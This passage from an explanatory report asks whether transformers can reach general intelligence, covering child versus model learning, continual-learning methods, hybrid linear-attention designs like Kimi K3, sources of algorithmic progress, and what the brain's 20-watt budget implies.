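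By November, the best score had risen to 82%, for Claude Fable 5.2. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick similarly called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks. These are serious failures under any definition of AGI that requires nearly all cognitive work.

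But they are not good evidence of a permanent barrier. Epoch AI had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If the architecture imposed a barrier, scores on some task would stay flat from one model to the next, despite good tools, enough memory and relevant training. The most plausible candidate is lasting learning after deployment, since most models' weights stay frozen.

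## Do brains learn in ways that transformers cannot?

People learn language from roughly a hundred-thousandth as many words as a leading model is trained on. They also keep learning as they work, whereas a model's weights usually stay frozen after release. Nobody has proved that a transformer can't learn as a person does, but models trained on about as much language as a child encounters still fall short of children. The methods that let a model keep learning during use either store the new knowledge outside its weights or have been tested only in small trials.

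### A child's words and a model's

By the age of thirteen, a child has heard about 100 million words. That is about 21,000 a day, or less than two hours of talk at 200 words a minute. Estimates vary, and *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the figure at about 50 million by the age of five, when children already handle syntax much as adults do. At that rate, a child would hear 130 million words by thirteen.

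The largest American developers don't publish the size of their training sets, but some others do. The Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion for a model whose tokens can each cover several words, which is equivalent to more than 15 trillion of other models' tokens. At four tokens for every three words, Kimi K2's training text comes to about 11.6 trillion words, which a child would need 1.5 million years to hear.

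Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Comparing the raw numbers overstates the difference between children and models, because a model also learns programming, medicine and many languages from its text, and no thirteen-year-old knows all that. A fair test would train a model on only as many words as a child encounters, then test both on the same tasks.

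### Training on a child's share of text

Researchers have run a test of this kind every year since 2023, in a contest called the BabyLM Challenge. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The most widely used measure is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Bazin and colleagues collected these scores:

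| | Words in training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | – | about 90% |
| Adults' combined judgement | – | 96% |

GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, is a transformer that learns both to predict the next word and to fill in gaps. Training it on far more text would hardly have improved its score. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights trained on trillions of tokens. Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first contest that models can learn robust grammar from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that resembles how a child learns.

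Bazin and colleagues are more sceptical, and results on the harder tests support their view. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, English speakers move the second "is", the one in the main clause, to the front. A learner who went by word order alone might move the first one instead and say "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Linguists have long used examples like this to argue that children are born with some knowledge of grammar, since they rarely hear the sentences that would teach them the rule. GPT-2 models scored barely above chance on forming questions, and did no better with 50 million words than with 10 million.

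The models also had an advantage over children in the first two contests, because entrants could train them on the same text as many times as they liked. Models trained for longer tended to score higher. The organisers have since limited training to about ten passes through the text because, as *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains, it is implausible that a child would hear every sentence hundreds of times. When the organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the new rule, its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, compared with 58.4 for the best new entry in the 100-million-word track in 2025.

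The latest scores, from the 10-million-word track, are still low. On 8 September 2026 the top model on the public leaderboard had an overall score of 42.25. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qiushi Engine, an AI research system at Zhejiang University, designed and trained this model autonomously. The overall score averages nine quite different measures, so it isn't the percentage of English that the model understands, and the component scores are more informative. Yang and colleagues compared ten leading entries, which scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP and 36% to 41% on everyday physical common sense, where guessing would get 37.5%.

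BabyLM matches models to children on the number of words but not on the amount of computation, which puts the models at a disadvantage. The 100-million-word GPT-BERT has about 120 million weights, and a brain has nearly a million times as many synapses. Training the model took about 10¹⁸ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. A brain does that much in twenty minutes, by Carlsmith's central estimate. A child may learn more from each sentence partly by using far more computation on it. Engineers can't simply copy this by making the network bigger, because a large network trained on little text tends to memorise it.

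A shortage of text also seems to prevent a second kind of learning, in which a model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on so few words could not do this reliably. They point to evidence that the attention patterns behind this ability form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, some 20 to 40 times what a child hears. A leading model can learn a new rule from three examples, but only after training on far more text than a child could hear.

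### Counting what a child sees

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry around 2 megabytes a second, which comes to about 115 terabytes. The model's 15.5 trillion training tokens, at four bytes each, come to 62 terabytes, so by this count the child has had more data. This also weakens LeCun's comparison of teenage drivers with driverless cars, since the teenager has already spent sixteen years watching things move.

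But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of the 115 terabytes is repetitive, because one moment of vision looks much like the next, and children born blind learn to talk and reason without any of it. Gul and colleagues report that no earlier BabyLM entry trained on images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models, and that entries which learned by interacting with another model did no better than those trained on text alone. These experiments were small, and training on captioned photographs is very different from handling a cup. Sensory experience probably explains a good deal about how children learn what objects do, but it is a weaker explanation of how they learn grammar from so few words.

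### Evolution as earlier training

Evolution may have done some of the child's learning in advance. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), Anthony Zador pointed out that colts walk within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt. He argued that most animal behaviour comes from innate wiring rather than clever learning. On this view, training a network corresponds to evolution and childhood combined, and the child's 100 million words are only the last stage of that process.

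The human genome is far too small to hold a large trained network. It has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 0.75 gigabytes. Specifying which of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons a synapse targets takes 37 bits, so listing the targets of all 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 460 terabytes, some 600,000 times the size of the genome. Even the trillion weights of the language model Kimi K2, at one byte each, would fill more than 1,300 genomes.

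Zador made this calculation himself and called the limit a "genomic bottleneck". He concluded that genes must encode compact rules for wiring a brain, and that this compression may have favoured rules that work in many situations. Compact rules can produce impressive innate skills, as the spider shows, but they can't contain the equivalent of trillions of words of reading. For general knowledge, then, evolution looks more like the engineers' search for an architecture and a training method than like the training run. Instructions for both can be short. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, for example, defines and trains a small transformer in about 600 lines of code.

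Opinions differ on how much of the recipe is hard to find. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, mostly rejects the idea that evolution filled the brain with intricate machinery that programmers would struggle to reproduce. He accepts that intelligence depends on some fine-tuned design, such as the network's layout and the settings of its learning rules, but thinks a small team might find it by trial and error. Language may also be unusually easy for the brain to learn. People pass on the forms that children can learn, so languages may have adapted to children as much as the reverse.

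### Why a working model stops learning

Brains have no separate phases for training and use. Olin-Ammentorp notes that people can apply new information immediately but also learn over longer periods, from the hours it takes to consolidate memories during sleep to the months it takes to learn physical skills.

Developers have several reasons to keep a released model fixed. A model that learned separately from each user would need different weight changes for each one, which would make batching their requests less efficient. If everyone's conversations changed the same weights, one customer's secrets could appear in another's answers, and malicious users could teach the model to misbehave. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch after users got it to post abuse. A model that keeps changing is also hard to test, since earlier safety results may no longer apply.

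The deeper technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other numbers, and then trained it to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it lost the ability to do the first. Each weight in a network contributes to many pieces of knowledge, but backpropagation adjusts it only to reduce the error on the current examples. If those examples don't include the old sums, training can overwrite the weights that produced them.

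Forgetting can be hard to detect. In controlled tasks, Yang and colleagues found that a model could recover its performance on familiar items after further training but fail to apply the same computation to new ones. A developer who tested only the familiar items would wrongly conclude that the model had kept the skill.

A widely accepted theory, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly set out in 1995, holds that the brain avoids the problem by learning at two speeds. The hippocampus records a new experience quickly, using patterns of activity that overlap little with those for other memories. Later, especially during sleep, it replays the experience to the cortex. The cortex changes slowly and receives the new material mixed in with the old, so it can fit the two together. Early evidence for this division came from the patient known as H.M. After surgeons removed most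 of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953, he could recall his childhood and hold a conversation but could form hardly any lasting memories of new events, somewhat like a language model with frozen weights, which can use its training and follow a conversation but can't store what it hears in its weights.

### Learning without changing the weights

The simplest substitute for lasting learning is the context window. A user puts instructions, examples or a whole manual into the prompt, and the model uses them as it writes. The network's weights don't change, so the model can no longer use this information once the text leaves the window. The method is still powerful, and GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games depended on it.

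External memory makes such lessons last longer:

1. After a task, the model writes a note about what it found out.
2. Software stores the note, usually with a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When a new request arrives, the software looks for the notes whose numbers are closest to those of the request.
4. It adds those notes to the prompt, and the model reads them along with the request.

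*Agentic Context Engineering* (Qizheng Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with a system that keeps a "playbook" of strategies and adds or edits individual entries after each attempt. On AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps, the playbook raised one model's average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. When a simpler system let the model rewrite all its notes at once, one rewrite shrank them from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, which was lower than with no notes.

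Lee and Hosangadi (2026), in *LIFE*, rate twelve approaches to continual learning and give only Agentic Context Engineering an unqualified yes for learning in real time. It is also the only one that works entirely outside the model. These are judgements rather than measurements, made by two engineers who use the method in their own design, but the ratings fit how most companies now build agents.

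Hendrycks and colleagues call reliance on huge context windows a "contortion" that hides a missing ability. The criticism is fair for some kinds of knowledge. A note can record which form a client prefers, but it is much harder to write down what an experienced editor notices in a bad paragraph. People acquire that skill through practice, while a model that stores only notes has to reconstruct it from them each time.

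### Changing the weights

Developers already update a model's weights by gathering new data, mixing in some of the old, training further, testing the result and releasing it as a new version. Mixing in old data does for the network roughly what replay does for the cortex. In 2024 Adam Ibrahim and colleagues showed that this mixture, with a suitable schedule for the size of the weight changes, could match training from scratch on all the data, for models with up to 10 billion weights. So forgetting need not stop a model from continuing to learn when its developer has the old data and enough computing power. But the model learns new material months late, and what an agent learned in one company's office may never be in the training data.

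Test-time training changes a model's weights while someone is using it. For a puzzle with a few worked examples, software makes extra versions by rotating the grids or swapping their colours. It hides one example's answer, trains a small set of additional weights to predict it, and repeats this with the other examples. The model then attempts the real question. In late 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues reported that this made a model with 8 billion weights up to six times as accurate on ARC puzzles. The software normally discards the additional weights afterwards, so what the model learned from one puzzle doesn't carry over to the next.

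Another version lets a model learn from a long document as it reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues trained such a model with 3 billion weights. It looks back over only a limited stretch of text and stores the gist of earlier passages by adjusting some of its weights. It predicted text as well as a model with full attention at lengths of up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length it ran 2.7 times as fast. It was much worse than the full-attention model at finding one detail hidden in a long text. People have a similar weakness, and they make up for it by keeping the document and looking things up in it.

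Lasting updates are harder because of forgetting. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tried a promising method in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Part of their model is a large table of memory slots, and each token uses only a few of them. To teach the model new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. They then checked how well it still answered an older set of questions:

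| Method of teaching the new facts | Fall in score on the old questions |
|---|---|
| Adjusting all the weights | 89% |
| Training a small set of added weights | 71% |
| Adjusting only selected memory slots | 11% |

All three methods taught the new facts about equally well. This is some of the best evidence that catastrophic forgetting depends on how engineers update a network and is not unavoidable in transformers. But the test covered simple facts and a model with about a billion weights. Even an 11% loss would be ruinous if it happened again with every week's learning.

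Nested learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google introduced in 2025, extends the idea of several learning speeds. A standard transformer has two, since what it holds in attention changes with every token and its weights never change after training. Behrouz and colleagues add blocks of weights that update at rates in between, some more often than others. Their model, Hope, averaged about 57% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 52% for a transformer of the same size trained on the same amount of text. This shows that the design works well as a language model, but the tests didn't measure whether it could keep learning a job for a year.

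No published test has come close to that. Most trials have covered one puzzle, one document or a few thousand facts, on models far smaller than the leading ones. An employee has to learn from scattered and sometimes mistaken feedback, decide what is worth remembering, and revise old habits without losing the good ones. Each existing method handles part of this.

### A new algorithm, or better engineering?

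Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks language models are the wrong starting point. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to imitate what people say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn from the consequences of its actions. He also said that continual learning would require a new architecture and remove the need for a separate training phase. Sutton's proposal, OaK ("Options and Knowledge"), is an agent that starts with no built-in knowledge of its world. It sets itself small goals, learns ways of behaving that reach them (the options), learns to predict where each option leads (the knowledge), and uses those predictions to plan. Lee and Hosangadi note that nobody has fully implemented OaK, so there are no results to compare with those of language models.

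Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which advocates of scale often quote, argues that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. His criticism of language models is consistent with that argument, because they learn mainly from human writing, which grows slowly, while an agent can always generate more experience.

Many people who build language models expect scale, longer contexts and better engineering to be enough. They argue that a machine doesn't have to learn as efficiently as a person if it can practise more. Thousands of copies can try a task at once and pool what they learn, and where software can check the answers, they can practise around the clock. This argument is strong for programming and mathematics, but it is weaker where each attempt is slow or expensive, as in running a company or testing a drug. Sample efficiency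 matters most in those jobs because thousands of copies can't, for example, each gain independent experience of running the same firm.

The two camps may also disagree less than they seem to. Test-time training and sparse memory are new learning algorithms, and both run inside networks that are recognisably transformers. If something like them worked at full scale, the result would be consistent with both Sutton's view that a different way of learning was necessary and his opponents' view that engineering could supply it.

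Byrnes agrees with Sutton that important ideas are missing, at least for the kind of AGI he has in mind, which could match the mathematician John von Neumann at inventing new science. But he expects those ideas to run on ordinary hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, he gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC from January 2023, with a single Nvidia RTX 4090, could run such an AGI at human speed once people had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. He gives an 85% chance that a PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

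Byrnes's argument about memory is as important as his low estimate of how much computation the brain does. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, but he thinks that everything a person has learned would compress to 100 billion bits or less, which is 12.5 gigabytes, or about half the memory of an RTX 4090. If he is right, a machine would not need the hundreds of data-centre chips needed to store the state of every synapse. He says his figures are rough, and they describe an algorithm that nobody has written, so the 75% is an informed guess and could easily be too high.

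Byrnes's position is still useful because it separates two claims that the argument from 20 watts combines. Someone can believe both that transformers learn in the wrong way and that existing chips are good enough. Byrnes also finds that the ratio of the computing needed to train a system to the computing needed to run it is about ten million times lower for brains than for an AGI extrapolated from language models. He says he has no great explanation for the difference. If a new algorithm closed even a small part of this gap, training would need fewer of the existing chips.

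## Is the transformer already being replaced?

Developers have already replaced much of the original transformer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) when it was released in July 2026, and about three-quarters of its layers do not use standard attention. The new layers run on the same chips as the old ones. In controlled tests, they need somewhat less text and computation, but this improvement is much smaller than the transformer's over the networks it replaced.

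### What counts as a transformer

The transformer dates from a 2017 paper on machine translation by researchers at Google. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, and Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describe a model that differs from it in most of its parts:

| | Transformer of 2017 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving information between positions | Full attention in every layer | Linear attention in 69 of 93 layers, full attention in 24 |
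| Weights used for each token | All | 104 billion of 2.8 trillion |
| Word order | A position signal added to each token | No position signal |
| Input to a layer | The running total of all earlier layers | A weighted choice among earlier layers |

K3 still turns text into tokens, passes them through a stack of layers, predicts the next token and learns by backpropagation. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* calls it a "mixture-of-experts transformer", which is right if any network with attention layers counts as a transformer, but wrong if attention has to move most of the information between positions.

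K3 still performed near the top after the change. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that it ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on a test of AI agents doing office work.

In November, K3.1 Pro changed the remaining 24 layers too, giving them sparse attention. For each new token, a small learned component selects at most 2,048 earlier positions, and attention covers only those, or about 0.2% of a million-token text. This saves arithmetic and memory traffic, but the chip still has to store every token's keys and values because a later token may need them.

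Other developers have moved in the same direction. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* reports that GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, adopted a form of sparse attention that DeepSeek had developed. The later GLM-5.3-Flash added Kimi's linear layers. IBM's Granite 4.0 has nine state-space layers, which are closely related to linear attention, for every attention layer. As recently as late 2025, Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* said that the most capable open-weight models all used variants of the original attention. Nobody outside the leading American companies knows how far those companies have moved in this direction.

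### How a linear-attention layer works

Standard attention compares each new token's query with the key of every earlier token, so the thousandth token needs about a thousand comparisons and the millionth needs a million. The work for a whole text therefore grows with the square of its length.

Linear attention leaves out softmax, the step that turns the scores into proportions. The output for a query q is then a plain sum over the earlier keys k and values v, and the sum can be rearranged:

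(q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q = Sq

Each term vkᵀ is a table made by multiplying every number in v by every number in k, and S is the sum of these tables. The layer adds each token's table to S and then discards the token's key and value. S stays the same size, so the millionth token takes no more work than the thousandth. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, S has 128 rows and 128 columns in Kimi K3, and each layer has many such tables.

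If the layer only ever added to S, old entries would pile up and blur together. Gated DeltaNet, the design that Kimi's layers extend, erases before it writes:

S′ = αS(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

S′ is the new table, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The number α, between 0 and 1, shrinks every entry in the table a little. The number β sets how completely the new value replaces whatever S held under the key k. Kimi's version gives each dimension of the key its own α. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) notes that these α values start out small, so early in training the layer retains mainly information from recent tokens.

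A small example shows what the layer gives up. Suppose it has to remember office phone extensions using keys of just two numbers, with α and β both set to 1:

1. Anna has the key (1, 0) and extension 3, so S becomes (3, 0).
2. Ben has the key (0, 1) and extension 7, so S becomes (3, 7). Both look-ups are still exact.
3. Cara has extension 5. Only two keys can be at right angles in two dimensions, so hers has to overlap with the others. With the key (0.6, 0.8), S becomes (1.56, 5.08).

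Looking up Cara's extension now gives exactly 5, but Anna's comes out as 1.56 and Ben's as 5.08. Standard attention would have kept three separate entries. A table with 128 columns has room for 128 keys at right angles to each other, and after that new entries start to damage old ones.

No update rule removes this limit entirely. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that recalling N unrelated facts of b bits each takes roughly N × b bits of memory, so any fixed-size memory fails on a long enough list. In the paper's small test, a recurrent network (one that carries a memory forward from token to token) with a state of 64 numbers got 99.4% of exact look-ups wrong. Adding one attention layer brought the errors to zero, although it also gave the network much more memory.

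A limited memory can still work well with a better update rule. State-space layers, such as those in the Mamba family, also carry a fixed-size state forward. They multiply the old state by one set of numbers and add the new input multiplied by another. The blogger jianyuh (2025) reports in notes on Moonshot's experiments that Kimi's layer solved recall puzzles perfectly up to 2,048 tokens, while Mamba-2, which lacks the erasing step, failed.

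Gated DeltaNet layers need much less memory than attention layers on long texts. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that at about 32,000 tokens, one attention layer in a model with 7 billion weights needs 128 to 512 megabytes for its cache, depending on the type of attention. A Gated DeltaNet layer needs about one megabyte at any length. Even compared with the smaller cache, the Gated DeltaNet layer saves memory on any text longer than about 270 tokens.

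Most developers therefore build hybrids, with one attention layer for every three linear ones. The attention layers can look up exact details, and the linear layers do the rest with less memory and computation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Kimi Linear* that this ratio cuts the cache by up to 75% and can make text generation six times as fast with a million-token context.

Some recurrent layers can also solve the five-cup problem in a single pass for any number of swaps, which a fixed stack of attention layers probably can't do. Olmo Hybrid doubles β in the erasing step. When β is close to 1, the erasing factor is approximately I − 2kkᵀ, which with the right key swaps two columns of S instead of erasing anything. A single layer can then follow the cups swap by swap. Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 don't double β, so their layers can erase but can't swap columns this way.

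Older recurrent networks such as LSTMs had to process training text one token at a time, which left most of a GPU idle. These newer layers update S using only multiplication and addition, so software can combine the updates for many tokens at once. This makes the layers suit GPUs nearly as well as attention does.

### Comparisons at equal computation

In the best large-scale test, Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion weights, on up to 6 trillion tokens. They kept almost everything except the architecture the same as in the institute's transformer, Olmo 3. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens, and its loss (prediction error) on web text with 35% fewer. The two models use about the same computation per token, so the hybrid reduced computation by about the same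 percentages.

Other results were more mixed. After a second stage of training, the hybrid scored 43.1 on a harder version of MMLU, compared with 36.6 for the transformer, but the two were level on a programming test that the developers had not used to guide their design. When the models had to find information in a text, the hybrid did better at 64,000 tokens (76.9 to 70.9) but worse at 4,000 (92.8 to 95.8). The attention layers that the hybrid replaced had looked back over only 4,096 tokens, so most of Olmo 3's layers already lacked full attention.

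Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models of each kind, with up to about a billion weights, on identical data. They fitted the results with a standard formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and tokens, and the exponents (unrelated to the α and β above) set how fast the loss falls toward E as N and D grow. The exponents did not differ detectably between the designs, but B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. With an exponent of 0.22 and everything else equal, the hybrid's lower B cuts the number of tokens it needs by a factor of (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8. In the full projection, the hybrid needs fewer tokens by a factor of 1.3 with a billion weights and 1.9 with 70 billion.

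The larger savings are less certain because they are extrapolated beyond the sizes tested. At 10²² FLOP, the formula predicts a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the difference is within the margin of error. At a billion weights, networks with only recurrent layers needed more tokens than the transformer. The results support adding recurrence to attention but give little reason to drop attention altogether.

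Moonshot ran a similar test on models with 48 billion weights, of which each token uses 3 billion. *Kimi Linear* scored 51.0 on the harder version of MMLU, while a model with full attention trained with the same recipe scored 47.2. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 turns computation into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2. The new layers account for only part of that gain, which also reflects better data and training.

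### Designs that depart further

LeCun's world models change what a network learns to predict. A video model that had to predict every pixel would use computation on details nobody can foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. In LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, one network summarises the visible part of a scene as a list of numbers, another summarises the hidden part, and a third predicts the second summary from the first. Training has to prevent the networks from giving every scene the same summary, which would make the predictions perfect but uninformative.

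Chen, Cong and colleagues, including LeCun, suggest in their hardware roadmap that JEPA could help AI reason about the physical world, but they give no results. The evidence comes from V-JEPA 2, a model with about a billion weights that LeCun's colleagues at Meta trained in 2025 on more than a million hours of video and then 62 hours of robot recordings. With its help, robot arms in unfamiliar labs picked up and placed new objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. This is promising for robotics, but it is a long way from writing software or proving theorems. V-JEPA 2's networks are also transformers, so LeCun's break with language models is more about training than architecture.

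Diffusion language models can fill in text in any order instead of writing from left to right. During training, the network learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens. To write an answer, it starts with every position blank, guesses all the tokens at once, keeps the guesses it gives the highest probability, and repeats. In 2025 Shen Nie and colleagues trained such a model, LLaDA, with 8 billion weights, and it did about as well on many tests as a Llama model of the same size. Later that year Ant Group made one with 100 billion weights by converting an ordinary language model.

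Each pass through a diffusion model can produce several tokens, so the chip fetches the weights less often for the same amount of text. That helps most when a machine serves one user, the case where brains have their clearest energy advantage. But in an earlier study, Nie and colleagues found that training diffusion models to the same loss as ordinary ones took about 16 times as much computation. Other researchers have found that diffusion models can overtake ordinary ones when text is scarce and both are trained on it many times, so the method may matter more as developers run out of new text. LLaDA, too, is a transformer, with attention that covers both earlier and later tokens.

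The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the company Sapient Intelligence, attracted attention in 2025 because it had only 27 million weights. It has one module that updates slowly for planning and another that updates quickly for details. Its developers compared the two modules to brain rhythms. With no training on general text, HRM scored 40% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, more than some large language models of the time.

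ARC Prize then tested what had produced the score. HRM solved 32% of a set of puzzles its developers had not seen. When the testers replaced the two modules with a plain transformer of the same size, the score changed by only about five percentage points. Most of the benefit came from an outer loop that feeds the model's answer back in for correction, and especially from using that loop during training. HRM had also trained on the example pairs from the puzzles it was tested on.

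Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung then removed the two-module design. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses one network with 7 million weights and scored 45% on the public puzzles. Vakde's small plain transformer, trained on ARC puzzles, scored 44%, which is further evidence that the brain-inspired hierarchy was not responsible for HRM's score. Lee and Hosangadi call HRM immature and say its advantages over transformers are unclear. Neither HRM nor its smaller successor writes text or does general work, so nobody knows whether the method would scale up.

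### Where the progress came from

Architecture has produced one very large gain in the recent history of AI, and that was the transformer itself. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that gain to particular changes. They trained small models with and without each improvement, added published estimates for what they could not test, and extrapolated to the scale of 2023. They could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold:

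| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. The transformer's advantage was only about eightfold in some of the smallest tests, but it grew with computation. The gains from post-2017 improvements to the transformer did not. Hybrids look more like those later improvements, since Merrill and colleagues found no difference between the scaling exponents of hybrids and transformers.

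The figure of 352 is uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and Ho points out in the Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of computation. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Patel and Han on Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, did test the effect of data. It combined model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The recipes include changes to the training procedure, so architecture alone contributed less than a factor of 3.7. This is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' result because the comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer.

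These experiments were small too, and Patel and Han suspect that careful text selection matters less for large models. They also note that many architectural changes were useful because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't appear as an efficiency gain in small experiments.

Evidence from large models also suggests that architecture plays a limited role. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models. Between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, training computation rose about 5,000-fold, and models improved by 2.5 points on the paper's scale. Methods shared across the industry, which include better data and training as well as architecture, accounted for 0.7 of those points. The rest came from computation, company-specific methods and differences between individual models.

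None of these estimates properly covers reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the past two years. Reinforcement learning changes how developers train a network and can leave the architecture unchanged. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also attributes most progress to data, but sees signs that large companies have become more willing to change their architectures. The hybrids of 2026 are consistent with this.

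The hybrids have required little change in hardware. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running language models, had to rewrite parts of its software for Kimi K3, but it prepared the model to run on ordinary Nvidia and AMD chips. The effect on timing is also small. Training computation for leading models has been growing fivefold a year, so the projected saving of 1.3 to 1.9 times equals two to five months of that growth. If AGI comes from a long series of such changes, it will have required more than the 2017 transformer but not a new kind of chip.

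A gain as large as the step from LSTMs to transformers would equal more than three and a half years of growth in computation. Researchers made that step on GPUs they already had. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the next such step could be hard to recognise, because a design that is far better at large scale may look ordinary, or even worse than other designs, in a small experiment.

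## What can the brain tell us about what machine intelligence requires?

Small experiments may not reveal which design works best at large scale, so researchers also look to the brain for guidance. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence is physically possible at that power. That doesn't mean a machine has to be as efficient as a brain or resemble one, because brains evolved under limits that mostly don't apply to machines. Some philosophers and physicists argue that intelligence depends on the material the brain is made of, but the evidence for that is weak.

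### What the existence proof covers

Let P(d) be the least power on which a design d can do a person's cognitive work. The brain manages on 20 watts, so the best possible design needs no more than that:

min P(d) ≤ 20 watts

This refutes the claim that the laws of physics make megawatts necessary, but it puts no limit on P for any other design. A transformer on GPUs might need 20 kilowatts, or might be unable to do the work at all, and a design that nobody has thought of might need one watt. The argument from 20 watts wrongly assumes that a figure sufficient for one design is a requirement for every other.

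A brain's energy use is a poor guide to how much energy other designs need. For example, a person who spends five minutes multiplying two eight-digit numbers on paper uses 6,000 joules in the brain alone, while a solar calculator does the same job in a fraction of a second on less than a thousandth of a watt.

### Why evolution would make brains efficient anyway

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, argues that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that intelligence depends on efficiency, because evolution would have produced an efficient brain either way. He writes about "transformative AI", which would reshape the world but need not match people at everything, but his reasoning applies equally to AGI.

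Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain were enough for human abilities, evolution could not have used it. At the same energy per neuron, it would draw 200 watts, twice what a whole human body uses, and a baby with such a brain could not be born. A longer childhood would allow more time to learn, but it would also expose the child to predators and accidents for longer. Natural selection already tests millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it can find clever ways to save resources with little extra testing. Kokotajlo adds that much of the brain's intricacy may exist to keep an animal interested in survival and reproduction, and may contribute little to its abilities.

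Bayes' rule shows how much the observation should change anyone's mind:

new odds = old odds × P(efficient brain, if AGI needs efficiency) ÷ P(efficient brain, if it doesn't)

If the two probabilities are 1 and 0.95 (invented values), someone who was 50% sure that AGI needs the brain's efficiency should now be 51% sure.

### The comparison with flight

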